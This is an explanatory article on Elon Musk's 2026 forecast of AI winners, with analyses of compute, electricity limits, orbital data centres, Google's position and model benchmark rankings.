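# Musk's forecast that Google will win AI in the West, China on Earth and SpaceX in space

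## What Musk wrote in March 2026 and what it could mean

In March 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, posted two short forecasts about who will lead in artificial intelligence. Both were replies to other people on X, the social network he owns. In the better-known one, from 19 March, he wrote, "Google will win the AI race in the West ..." About three days earlier he had written that SpaceX would, after a few years, "far exceed everyone combined". The "AI race" is a loose name for the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and profit from them. Musk did not define the term in either post, which is much of the reason his forecast is hard to judge.

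### The two exchanges

The earlier exchange began with a claim that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could win the race. Musk partly agreed. Sri (2026), in *SpaceX Will ‘Far Exceed Everyone Combined’ In AI Race, Says Elon Musk*, quotes his answer of about 16 March, "For a few years, then SpaceX will far exceed everyone combined," and his later correction to "everyone else combined". The correction matters because SpaceX cannot exceed a total that includes itself. To exceed everyone else combined, it needs more than half of whatever is being counted. Musk treated these remarks as predictions, writing in another reply, to a post about AI-focused companies crushing everyone else, that he was not saying he wanted this to happen, "just that it will".

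On 19 March, Musk was replying to a different complaint, this one about Gemini 3.0, a version of Google's main family of AI models. It came from Bindu Reddy, who heads the start-up Abacus AI and used to work at Google. Inshorts' *Indian-origin ex-Google exec criticises firm for lagging in AI race* quotes her asking what stopped Google from dropping its side projects and "training 100 models from 100 teams in parallel", then picking a combination that produced something decent.

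Google was already retiring the model Reddy disliked. It had launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, when Musk sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a one-word "Congrats" (Storyboard18, 2025). By 3 March 2026, Sloan (2026), in *Maybe the G in AGI stands for Gemini*, was welcoming a new 3.1 model and complaining that Google had suddenly begun to retire Gemini 3 Pro. Musk replied to Reddy's complaint with a forecast about the whole AI contest, without disputing her view of the product or taking up her proposal.

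### How a rocket company came to own an AI company

SpaceX builds and launches rockets and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. Its AI business came from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Musk had helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but came to dislike the company and started xAI as a rival in 2023. xAI later bought X. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had bought xAI, which put Grok, Starlink and X under one owner, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*.

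The companies did not disclose the terms, but Sri gives the reported values as about $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI. xAI became a unit of SpaceX and was later renamed SpaceXAI, although regulatory requirements keep the two businesses' operations separate. So when Musk wrote "SpaceX" in March, the company made AI models as well as rockets.

xAI was in poor shape. On 16 March, around the day of the "far exceed" post, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a gradual exodus of staff and Musk's plan to rebuild the company from the ground up. Two days earlier, Musk had promised in a post that xAI would catch up with the leaders within the year (covered by Teslarati, 2026). His confidence that SpaceX would pass everyone makes more sense as a claim about computing capacity, since it can hardly have rested on how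 Grok was doing at the time.

People in the industry call that capacity compute. Companies use it for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both need chips and electricity, so people often measure compute by the electric power it draws, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, and drawing that much power continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Frontier models, which are at or near the best general capability available at the time, take a great deal of compute to train and to serve to millions of people.

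Musk justified the merger by arguing that the Earth will not be able to supply enough power for AI to keep growing. In his view, the growth would have to come from orbital data centres, which are satellites that carry AI chips, run on solar power and send results to the ground. "In the long term, space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale," he wrote when he announced the deal. "SpaceX in space" almost certainly refers to these data centres.

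### How Google could win the West while China wins the Earth

Readers immediately questioned whether the predictions in the 19 March post were consistent. NDTV's *Elon Musk Picks His Winners In The Global AI Race* quoted users, including one who asked, "How does Google win in the West if China wins the Earth?" The West is on Earth, so a Chinese victory on Earth would seem to leave Google with nothing. SpaceX is also a Western company, so if it ends up ahead of everyone else combined, Google has not won the West either, at least not for good. The list also mixes two companies with a country, so it isn't clear whether Google is competing against a single Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek, or all of them together.

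Another user asked Musk whether he was saying that Grok was already out of the race. Strictly, he was not, since Grok belongs to SpaceX, one of his three predicted winners. But he seemed to be conceding the Western contest, where Grok competes with Gemini and ChatGPT today.

NDTV took the three places to be separate arenas: Western markets, China's domestic and global influence, and space technology. On this reading, Western customers would buy from Google, Chinese firms would hold their own sphere, and SpaceX would supply AI for use in space. But there are almost no customers for AI in orbit. An orbital data centre would serve people on the ground and compete for the same customers as Google's data centres in Iowa or Finland. NDTV mentioned automation and deep-space exploration as uses, but a market of that size could not make SpaceX larger than all its rivals combined. The reading also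 requires "on Earth" to mean "in China", which would be a strange use of the phrase.

Treating the West, Earth and space as separate arenas makes more sense if they refer to where the hardware is rather than where the customers live. Google would then run the most compute in the West, China the most on Earth, and SpaceX the most in orbit, and all three could be true at once. Musk did not say this in March, though he tends to measure AI in compute.

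The posts can also be read as describing successive stages. On 16 March Musk himself put Google ahead for a few years, followed by SpaceX. In August 2025, according to GMX's *Elon Musk*, he had called Google the most likely leader because it had the most compute and data "for now", but added that this might change in a few years. On Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, according to The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Reveals Key For U.S. To Win AI Race Vs. China*, he said that the United States will win in the near term and that the long term depends on which country has the stronger manufacturing base. Before March 2026 he had also predicted that xAI and Google would compete with each other first and then face China.

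That last remark removes the contradiction by dividing the race into stages, like a tournament, so a company can win in the West and still lose worldwide. But the stages don't explain when China would lead, because Musk's sequence of 16 March goes directly from Google to SpaceX.

An interview from February 2026 offers a way to fill the gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Musk that, without something like a breakthrough in humanoid robots, China would dominate AI along with the manufacture of cars and robots. Musk agreed that China "will utterly dominate" without breakthrough innovations in the United States. He then said that scaling AI in space would take humanoid robots, AI that works in the physical world, and a million tons a year to orbit. If there were also a mass driver on the Moon, a machine for flinging cargo off the surface without rockets, he said, "I call that winning".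 He still linked AI in space to competition with China in November 2026, when he told the investor Ron Baron that he thought moving AI into space was the only way to compete with China, as Миронов (2026) reported in *Маск предложил перенести ИИ в космос для конкуренции с Китаем*.

Given these remarks, "China on Earth" seems to mean that China wins if the contest stays on the ground, and that an American company can avoid losing by going to orbit. Google would still win in the West, but only there or only for a short time. This reading fits more of Musk's statements than any other, although he did not include this explanation with the post.

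Or he may just have been joking. His reply was a single line that named three increasingly large places and gave the largest to his own company. He also had a commercial reason to finish on SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. The choice of winners wasn't original either. In December 2025 the software developer Pieter Levels wrote in *I bought over $1M in Google because Sergey returned* that Google, Musk and the Chinese would probably win. He based this on the models he used in his own business, and his reasoning didn't involve rockets. Although Musk's wording was probably a joke, he probably holds the view behind it, since he has repeated parts of it at greater length and in more serious settings. In August 2026 he called China "by far the strongest competitor in AI", as Webull's *Elon Musk Says China Is ‘By Far’ Strongest AI Competitor*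 reported.

### What would count as winning

Not everyone in the industry expects a winner. When Pichai was asked in May 2025 about his main competitors, including Musk, he answered, "I think all of us are going to do well in this scenario" (Fortune, 2025). "Win" can mean having the best model, the most compute, the most users or the most revenue, and one company may not lead in all of them.

Musk has used more than one of these measures. In August 2025 he picked Google for its compute and data. In July 2026 he judged by the best model, writing that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, was "obviously currently the leader in AI" because nobody else had released a model as good as its Mythos and Fable. Zimmermann (2026), in *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, compared this with Musk's September 2025 statement that winning was never a possible outcome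 for Anthropic, a statement he took back in July. His praise weakens the case for naming Google alone as the Western winner, but it does not strictly contradict the March forecast, since a company can lead in July and lose later.

If Musk meant that the winner would have the best model, his forecast did not match the state of AI in March 2026 very well. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose ranking had prompted Musk's promise that xAI would catch up, put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie. He placed xAI about seven months behind them and the Chinese developers about nine. On this reading, Musk was predicting that the Chinese developers, who were last in the ranking, would overtake all three leaders.

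Ranking companies by compute can give a quite different order. SpaceX, for example, rents computing capacity to other AI companies, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that its customers included Anthropic and Google. SpaceX then had 1.4 gigawatts of nameplate (rated maximum) compute and expected to pass two gigawatts by the end of the year. So a company can own the machines on which a tenant runs a better model than the owner's. Musk seems to have had tenants' dependence on SpaceX in mind in July when he added that he would never cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly.

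If winning means having the most users, price matters. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) noted in August that price was becoming a decisive advantage for many users, so a cheap model that is good enough may reach more people than the best one. Measuring by revenue could give a different result, because low prices attract users but reduce what each one pays. A company that mainly rents out compute could earn a great deal with few users of its own.

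The word "combined" in the 16 March post limits what Musk could have meant. Gigawatts and dollars can be added up, and so can users, roughly, though a simple sum would count people who use several services more than once. Model quality can't be added up, because Gemini and Claude have no combined intelligence that a third model could exceed. Musk must therefore have had some quantity in mind, most likely compute. Fortune (2026) had reported in February on his plan for SpaceX to launch more AI capacity than everything else on Earth combined, which is nearly the same phrase. The 19 March post contains no such clue. "Win" there could refer to compute, money, users or model quality, and it need not mean the same thing for Google as it does for China.

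Musk gave no date on 19 March either, and on 16 March he said only "a few years". His other remarks from 2026 are more definite. In February's merger announcement he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two to three years. In May, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*, he told critics to wait three years, and reminded them that SpaceX had achieved nothing of note at that age. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026) reported his August post that orbital compute would be the only way to scale AI from "probably sometime in 2029", because of power shortages and trouble getting permits on land. These remarks suggest he expects the advantage to move to orbit in 2028 or 2029. SpaceX would still have to build more capacity there than everyone else has put together, and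 he gave no year for that in any of the three remarks.

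## Why Musk thinks chips and electricity decide the race

In March 2026, the same month as the two forecasts, a user on X predicted that AI hardware would get more expensive because supply could not keep up with demand. Musk replied that the "limiting factor will shift from chips to energy on Earth" and then go "back to chips when space solar (star) power is unlocked". The limiting factor is the scarcest thing a company needs to add compute.

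Assigning a winner to each of those three periods gives a forecast close to the one in Musk's 19 March post. While chips are scarce, a company like Google has the advantage because it designs its own. When electricity is scarce, the advantage passes to China, where the supply is growing quickly. Once satellites can run chips on sunlight, it passes to SpaceX, which has the rockets to launch them. Musk never laid out the argument in this form, but most of its steps appear in his February interview with Patel.

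### From chips to power and back

Musk told Patel that AI companies are rarely more than about six months apart in their ideas, because people who change jobs take the ideas with them. If companies soon have similar methods, they differ mainly in hardware, and "whichever company can scale hardware the fastest will be the leader". He expected that company to be xAI.

Musk said the world's output of chips was rising exponentially while electricity output outside China was more or less flat, so at some point there would be more chips than anyone could switch on. He expected owners of large clusters to reach that point towards the end of 2026, with chips "piling up" unused. He made an exception for chips in cars and robots, which are spread over a wide area and can charge at night.

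The rule behind this is simple enough to write as a formula:

usable compute = the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power needed per chip)

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gives a reference ratio of about 40,000 of its Rubin chips per 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts each, so a million chips need 2.5 gigawatts. An owner with a million chips but only two gigawatts can run 800,000 of them, and the other 200,000 sit idle. Buying more chips would not help this owner, but another half a gigawatt would power the idle ones. If the owner had three gigawatts instead, more chips would help and more power would not.

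The answer depends heavily on how much power each chip needs. Musk said that 330,000 of Nvidia's older GB300 chips take about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or roughly three kilowatts each. At that rate, two gigawatts would run only 660,000. His figure includes networking and storage equipment, plus 40% for cooling on the hottest day of the year and another 20–25% so that operators can take generators offline for repairs. Because these two allowances compound, less than 60% of the generating capacity goes to the computing equipment.

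In Musk's account, reaching orbit removes the power limit and makes chips scarce again. He described launching a million tons a year at 100 kilowatts per ton, or 100 gigawatts, which would take 100 million large chips a year at a kilowatt each. Patel put the world's AI compute at the time at perhaps 20 to 25 gigawatts, so Musk was talking about adding four or five times that much each year.

Chipmakers can't supply that. Musk said a new factory takes about five years to reach high-volume production, and that memory chips worried him more than processors. His proposed solution is to make his own chips through a project called Terafab. Three days after the 19 March post, Carlson and Grush (2026) reported that Tesla and SpaceX would run the project jointly in Austin.

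### Does compute predict who leads?

The companies involved spend as if chips and electricity decide the race. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put the largest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters this year at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's economic output. These companies could all be wrong, and some of the money is for serving customers rather than building better models.

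Estimates of compute roughly match the model rankings. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Why America Wins* that the leading American company had 10–15% of the world's compute, and China as a whole about 15%. If the leader's share is that small, several companies can have enough to compete for first place, which fits the three-way tie in Wildeford's March ranking. China's developers came last in that ranking. Their combined share was as large as the American leader's, but they divide it among themselves. In the group's scenario, China narrows the gap by putting two-thirds of its compute into one national project.

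SpaceX also fits this pattern at first. xAI trailed the leaders in the same ranking, and SpaceX's 1.4 gigawatts in August was only 6 or 7% of Patel's February figure for the world. Its actual share in August was probably lower, because the world total had grown since February.

But a shortage of compute doesn't explain why xAI was behind, since it had some to spare. In May, Lambert (2026) criticised Musk in *Musk abandoned his own ‘solar electric economy’ to burn gas* for selling unused compute to Anthropic, one of the leaders, which Musk had called "misanthropic and evil" three months earlier. If hardware decided the order, xAI should have been ahead of Anthropic.

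The correlation is hard to interpret because success can also bring compute. Companies with better models earn more and find investors more easily, so they can buy or rent more chips. In February Patel gave annual revenues of about $20 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and $1 billion for xAI. Total compute is also an imperfect measure of what a company can put into its next model, because much of it goes to inference for existing customers.

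So a company probably needs a great deal of compute to be near the front, but the amount doesn't determine how companies with enough of it rank. This weakens Musk's conclusion more than his premise. Whoever controls the limiting input can use it or sell it to a competitor. The handful of firms that cast blades for gas turbines, for example, have gained full order books from their position, not a lead in AI. To lead in models as well as in compute, SpaceX would have to keep its capacity for itself and use it well.

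### Getting more from the same compute

The same amount of compute also achieves more each year, because researchers keep finding better ways to train models. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They based the estimate on language models from 2012 to 2023. At the eight-month rate, a result that takes a gigawatt of computing today would take 125 megawatts two years later.

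These gains make it easier to catch up with last year's best model, but not necessarily with this year's leader, which can use the same methods on more hardware. The same researchers found that growth in compute had improved performance even more than better methods had, which supports Musk's view.

The estimate also shows roughly how much extra hardware makes up for a lead in methods. If the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months, rivals need about 1.7 times as much compute to match a company whose methods are six months ahead, the largest gap Musk thinks is usual. The range for the halving time puts that figure between 1.3 and 2.3. A rival with 20% more chips would stay behind, while one with three times as many would move ahead. Musk's view that hardware decides the race therefore makes sense if companies' compute differs by large multiples, as he expects once SpaceX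 has chips running in orbit. It fits today's leaders much less well if their shares of compute are as close as the rankings suggest.

Efficiency hasn't reduced the demand for electricity so far, either. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* attributes this to growing numbers of users and to energy-intensive uses such as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own.

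### The case that electricity is the limit

Musk has experience of the electricity problem through xAI, which had to connect a group of gas turbines to get a gigawatt running for its Colossus 2 data centre. It had trouble with permits in Tennessee, so it built the power plant over the state line in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back. Connecting to the public grid is also slow. Musk says a utility will take a year just to study a request for a large connection.

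He also told Patel that the turbines were "sold out through 2030". The scarce parts are the blades and vanes, which only three companies in the world cast. A buyer can get everything else 12 to 18 months earlier. Musk thought SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make the blades and vanes themselves.

Other evidence suggests he isn't exaggerating much about the queues. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and transformers were scarce too. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* puts the projects waiting to connect to grids worldwide at more than 2,500 gigawatts, about five times the average electricity use of the United States. That total includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so some of the waiting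 projects would help relieve the shortage.

The IEA's November 2026 outlook adds to the case. The agency used satellite images to track construction at 93 large AI sites, which together would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly the United Kingdom's peak demand. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026) that the planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would use more than those markets' current peak load if companies built them all. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concluded that power grids, not AI chips, were the real bottleneck.

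### Why it may be a matter of price and time

The same outlook still projects rapid growth in data centres. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) gives the projected demand as roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, equivalent to a constant 114 gigawatts. The satellite images also showed capacity rising tenfold in two years, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim in February that people "already are" hitting a wall.

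A slowdown does seem likely. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. The agency expects it to triple by 2030, or grow about 25% a year. Compute can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Musk's claim that electricity output is flat outside China was roughly true of rich countries until recently. Electrek reports that electricity consumption in these countries is growing again after about 15 flat years, and that they will account for about a fifth of the growth in world demand through 2030. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that flat output is a policy choice and partly a result of economics. Countries have little reason to add power plants when demand isn't growing, so 15 years without growth don't show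 how fast they could build for some of the richest companies in the world.

Epoch AI argues that American developers can get around the grid with gas turbines, batteries and off-grid solar if they pay more. Patel gave the main reason to take this seriously when he told Musk that energy is only 10–15% of the total cost of owning a data centre. Doubling the price of energy would raise the total cost by 10–15%, and tripling it by 20–30%. An owner who leaves chips switched off saves the energy bill but still wastes most of the money, so they should be willing to pay several times the normal price for power.

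Developers are already doing this with gas. The IEA estimates that onsite gas plants could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide, between a third and a half of what the 93 large AI sites would need, according to Eco-Business. Kitson (2026) projects in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030. Musk has made the same choice. xAI plans to buy $2.8 billion more in gas turbines, after spending $697 million on Tesla's large batteries, according to *Elon Musk has given up on solar power (on Earth)*.

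Solar power would avoid the turbine queue. A chip that costs $20,000 and draws one kilowatt would need four kilowatts of panels if, as Patel assumed, panels on the ground average 25% of their rated output. Those panels would cost $1,000 to $1,200 at the Chinese price Musk quoted, $0.25 to $0.30 per watt. Running the chip through the night might take 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries, which would cost $3,600 at $200 per kilowatt-hour. Musk complained of American tariffs of "several hundred percent". A 300% tariff on the panels would bring the total to around $8,000 before land and installation, which is expensive for electricity but still well under half the price of the chip.

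Musk's strongest objection to solar power on Earth is that it takes time to build. He agreed that it is "a good way to go", but said that it takes a while to find land, get permits and pair the panels with batteries. In a race, a year's delay can matter more than the price. But this argument makes power a limit on how fast companies can grow rather than on how much compute the Earth can support.

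Musk also said that American power plants can produce over 1,000 gigawatts at peak, while average use is about 500. He wanted to use the gap to charge robots and cars at night, but did not apply the idea to data centres. A data centre could also use some of the gap if it cut its demand or switched to batteries during the few busiest hours. Not all of the gap is usable, because it includes solar panels that produce nothing after dark. But the International Institute of Refrigeration lists flexible connection agreements and large batteries among the ways to free up significant capacity.

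Musk expects chips to pile up by the end of 2026, but the IEA's reports from this year describe shortages of both chips and power equipment. Over the past year, advanced chips, turbines and transformers became harder to get, and high-bandwidth memory was also scarce. Some owners may well have chips they can't power. But if this were widespread, companies would be cutting their orders and chips would be getting easier to buy.

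Much of the disagreement between Musk and Patel is about scale. Patel asked why companies couldn't build more turbines and solar farms for the next few data centres. Musk had in mind a terawatt, which is twice the average electricity use of the United States and at least 40 times the AI compute that existed in February. Nobody has shown that American companies could build that much on land in a few years.

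He also pointed out that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy. That is true but has little bearing on this decade, because even that share is tens of thousands of times all the electricity people generate. Musk seems to accept that the Earth won't run out of energy. In March, *Elon Musk Has An Out-Of-The-World Solution For Solving AI Power Crisis* (Bose, 2026) quoted his estimate that AI in space would be far more cost-effective long before "you exhaust potential energy sources on Earth". By that reasoning, the case for orbit depends on the cost of putting a chip there.

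## Google's case for winning in the West

If hardware decides the race on Earth, Google is the natural Western company to bet on. Musk favoured it in August 2025 because of its compute and data, writing in a post quoted by GMX that Google "currently has the highest probability of being the leader". He made an exception for "real-world AI", by which he probably meant cars and robots, the business of his company Tesla. He added that the major AI companies, including xAI, would continue to prosper.

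"Google will win" is a much stronger claim, and Google's record in 2026 makes it hard to support. Its best model has ranked both first and tenth on one widely watched index that year, even though the company's advantages stayed much the same.

### From chips to users and back to chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A developer that relies on Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit on every chip and competes with Nvidia's other customers for deliveries. Google avoids both problems for part of its supply, so the same budget should buy it more compute. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, also described a Google network that can link a million AI chips in data centres at several sites into one supercomputer. That would help if no single site could get enough electricity for the largest training runs.

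Google can get its models to people more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can, because it can put Gemini into products that people already use instead of having to persuade them to try a new one. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users by July. The Gemini app had 950 million, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) says it reached a billion in October.

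ChatGPT was still ahead of the Gemini app a year earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, while Google was reporting 650 million monthly users for Gemini. A weekly count leaves out people who come only once or twice a month, so the gap was larger than the difference between these figures. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has far fewer users than either company.

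Businesses pay for Gemini through Google Cloud, which rents out computing and software. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. NetEase's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), which includes a translated transcript of the earnings call of Google's parent company, Alphabet, puts the cloud business's operating margin at 36.2%, up from 23.7% a year earlier. Customers' use of Google's models more than quadrupled over the year, to almost 32 billion tokens a minute (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). The profits can in turn pay for more chips.

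Musk's point about data is harder to check because there is no good public measure of whose data is better. Google knows what people search for, and YouTube is an enormous collection of video. But developers also train on text from the public web, which is open to Google's rivals too.

Google's engineers also use its models. Pichai told investors in October that the Chrome, advertising and search teams had delivered 35% more code with 30% fewer errors by using Gemini 4 Argon, which was then a few weeks old. He expected AI to speed up the training and release of new models over the next 12 months. But OpenAI and Anthropic could benefit from their own models in the same way, so this alone would not put Google ahead.

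### How much more Google can spend

Alphabet's capital spending, most of which now goes to AI, was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier. That quarter's spending is about 1.7 times the combined annual revenue that Patel gave for OpenAI and Anthropic in February, though their revenues have probably grown a great deal since then.

Alphabet plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that spending is expected to reach $300 billion in 2027, although on the earnings call management promised only a significant increase. The 2026 plan is about 30% of the Carnegie Endowment's total for the largest American technology companies this year. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors' money and rented compute.

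This spending now exceeds the cash that Google's businesses produce. Alphabet's operations generated $42.3 billion in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than its capital spending, compared with a shortfall of $5.9 billion in the second quarter. In June it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, some extending past 2031. According to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026), a fall in Alphabet's share price erased more than $500 billion of market value.

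Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter, so it is not about to run out of money. Part of the shortfall came from a $5.2 billion European fine and from inventory of TPUs for customers who had already signed contracts. But investors now have a say in how long Alphabet can keep running a shortfall, which weakens one of Google's advantages over companies that have always depended on investors.

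Google's search business also complicates its position in AI, despite its user numbers. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, even though the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. Management gave several reasons, including that AI Mode currently earns less per search than traditional search. Google is putting more advertisements into AI answers, which may solve the problem. Until it does, Google loses some revenue when it moves people from ordinary search to AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no search business to protect.

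Google does not keep all its compute for Gemini either. NetEase reports that Google Cloud's backlog, the value of its signed but unfulfilled contracts, is $561 billion. Google expects to turn slightly more than 55% of that, or a little over $300 billion, into revenue within two years. Much of the backlog is computing that Google has promised to other companies. Google has also begun to supply TPUs for customers' own data centres and expects these sales to grow considerably in 2027. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, so Google's chips help train and run models that compete with Gemini.

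Google doesn't have enough compute for its own needs. Pichai said that limited capacity was holding back use of Argon, and Google planned to rent more from other companies in the fourth quarter. Musk picked Google for its compute, but Google already rents some of it from his company SpaceX.

### What the model rankings measure

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that companies and journalists often use to compare them. It released the fifth version on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up a quarter of the index. The nine tests include office assignments, writing code that a project's maintainer would accept, research tasks in physics and other sciences, and hard factual questions. The factual test also rewards models that admit when they don't know. Tests with private questions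 or answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

The office assignments show how a result turns into index points. Each model gets an Elo rating, a score based on comparisons between models, like the ratings of chess players. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of models, gives the conversion:

test score = (Elo rating − 500) ÷ 2,000

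Gemini 4 Neon's Elo rating of 1,700 on this test converts to a score of 0.6. The test has a weight of 15%, so it adds nine points to the model's total. Another 100 Elo points would add only 0.75. Two models one point apart on the overall index may therefore be about equally useful, and one can easily be better at coding and worse at physics. Artificial Analysis says that the index may not apply directly to every use.

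Raschka also points out that a model's score can differ between versions of the index because the tests have changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 57 when it came out but only 30 on the version that Artificial Analysis was using in late September. Ranks are therefore easier to compare over time than scores.

### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Gemini 3 Pro, the model Reddy complained about in March, ranked first at its launch in November 2025 but had fallen to third by January. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in* gives it 48 points, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 50 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49. Google regained first place in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6, at less than half the cost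 of its rivals. Musk wrote his forecast a few weeks after this success.

Google then fell a long way behind. For more than seven months it released no new large model, only versions of Flash, its faster and cheaper line. Pichai had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it was still in testing in late July. In August FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with AI, put Google's best entries about 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Google's best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth. That week Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "gemini who?" In August Axios also described an exodus of Google's top AI talent, including its chief scientist.

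Google recovered even faster than it had declined. On 30 September it released Gemini 4 Argon to selected users. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on its index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same version. The improvement came partly from better results on agent tasks, where a model carries out a job in many steps, and partly from fewer false answers. When Argon lacked the answer to a question, it gave a wrong one 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

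Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that in October Google DeepMind credited more compute and more investment in its organisation for Argon doing better than the laboratory's own trend predicted. DeepMind had seen no significant acceleration from AI doing its research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. That DeepMind itself named compute as a cause is some of the best evidence for Musk's view of Google, but its account doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better organisation. The account is also hard to reconcile with Pichai's statement the same month that AI had begun to help Google train and release models faster.

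Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October and took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. It led on four of the nine tests, mostly in science and knowledge, but not in coding or office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Google first offered it only to selected users, starting with people who defend computer networks. Most customers still had to go to Anthropic or OpenAI for the best model they could get, so Carbon's first place was better evidence of what Google could build than of a lead in the market.

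It lasted less than three weeks. By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The next day Google publicly released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61 and came third, probably about a point behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

Neon's price may matter more than its rank. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) tested it as a coding agent and found that it did about as well as two Anthropic models. Neon cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

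Those figures make Google cheaper than Anthropic, but not necessarily than OpenAI. The day before Neon's release, OpenAI had the cheapest model at most levels of performance, and Anthropic or Meta had the cheapest at the rest. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's smaller model, scored 57 on the main index at roughly a dollar per task, while Neon scored 61 at $6.44. On a lower setting, Neon can match Carbon's score of 60 for less than half of Carbon's usual $7.76. Neon may be good value for customers who need the extra few points, but Sol is probably the better value for simpler work.

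Google also trailed in another set of tests from November. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in areas where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. They called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

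### Whether Musk changed his mind in July

Musk praised Anthropic in July, during Google's long gap between large models, in an exchange on X about whether he could "kill" the company. ChinaTechNews' *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026) quotes the beginning of his post, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic." He expected Anthropic to have its next model, Mythos 2, ready soon, so he apparently did not think its lead was about to disappear.

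The index's rankings at the time matched his view. Three Anthropic models held the top places, just ahead of Musk's Grok 4.5. Anthropic had released its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June and then restricted access to them worldwide because of American export controls. The government had lifted the controls by the time of Musk's post.

The post probably doesn't withdraw the March forecast. Musk called Anthropic "currently the leader", using the same qualification he had applied to Google in August 2025, and the quoted post doesn't mention Google.

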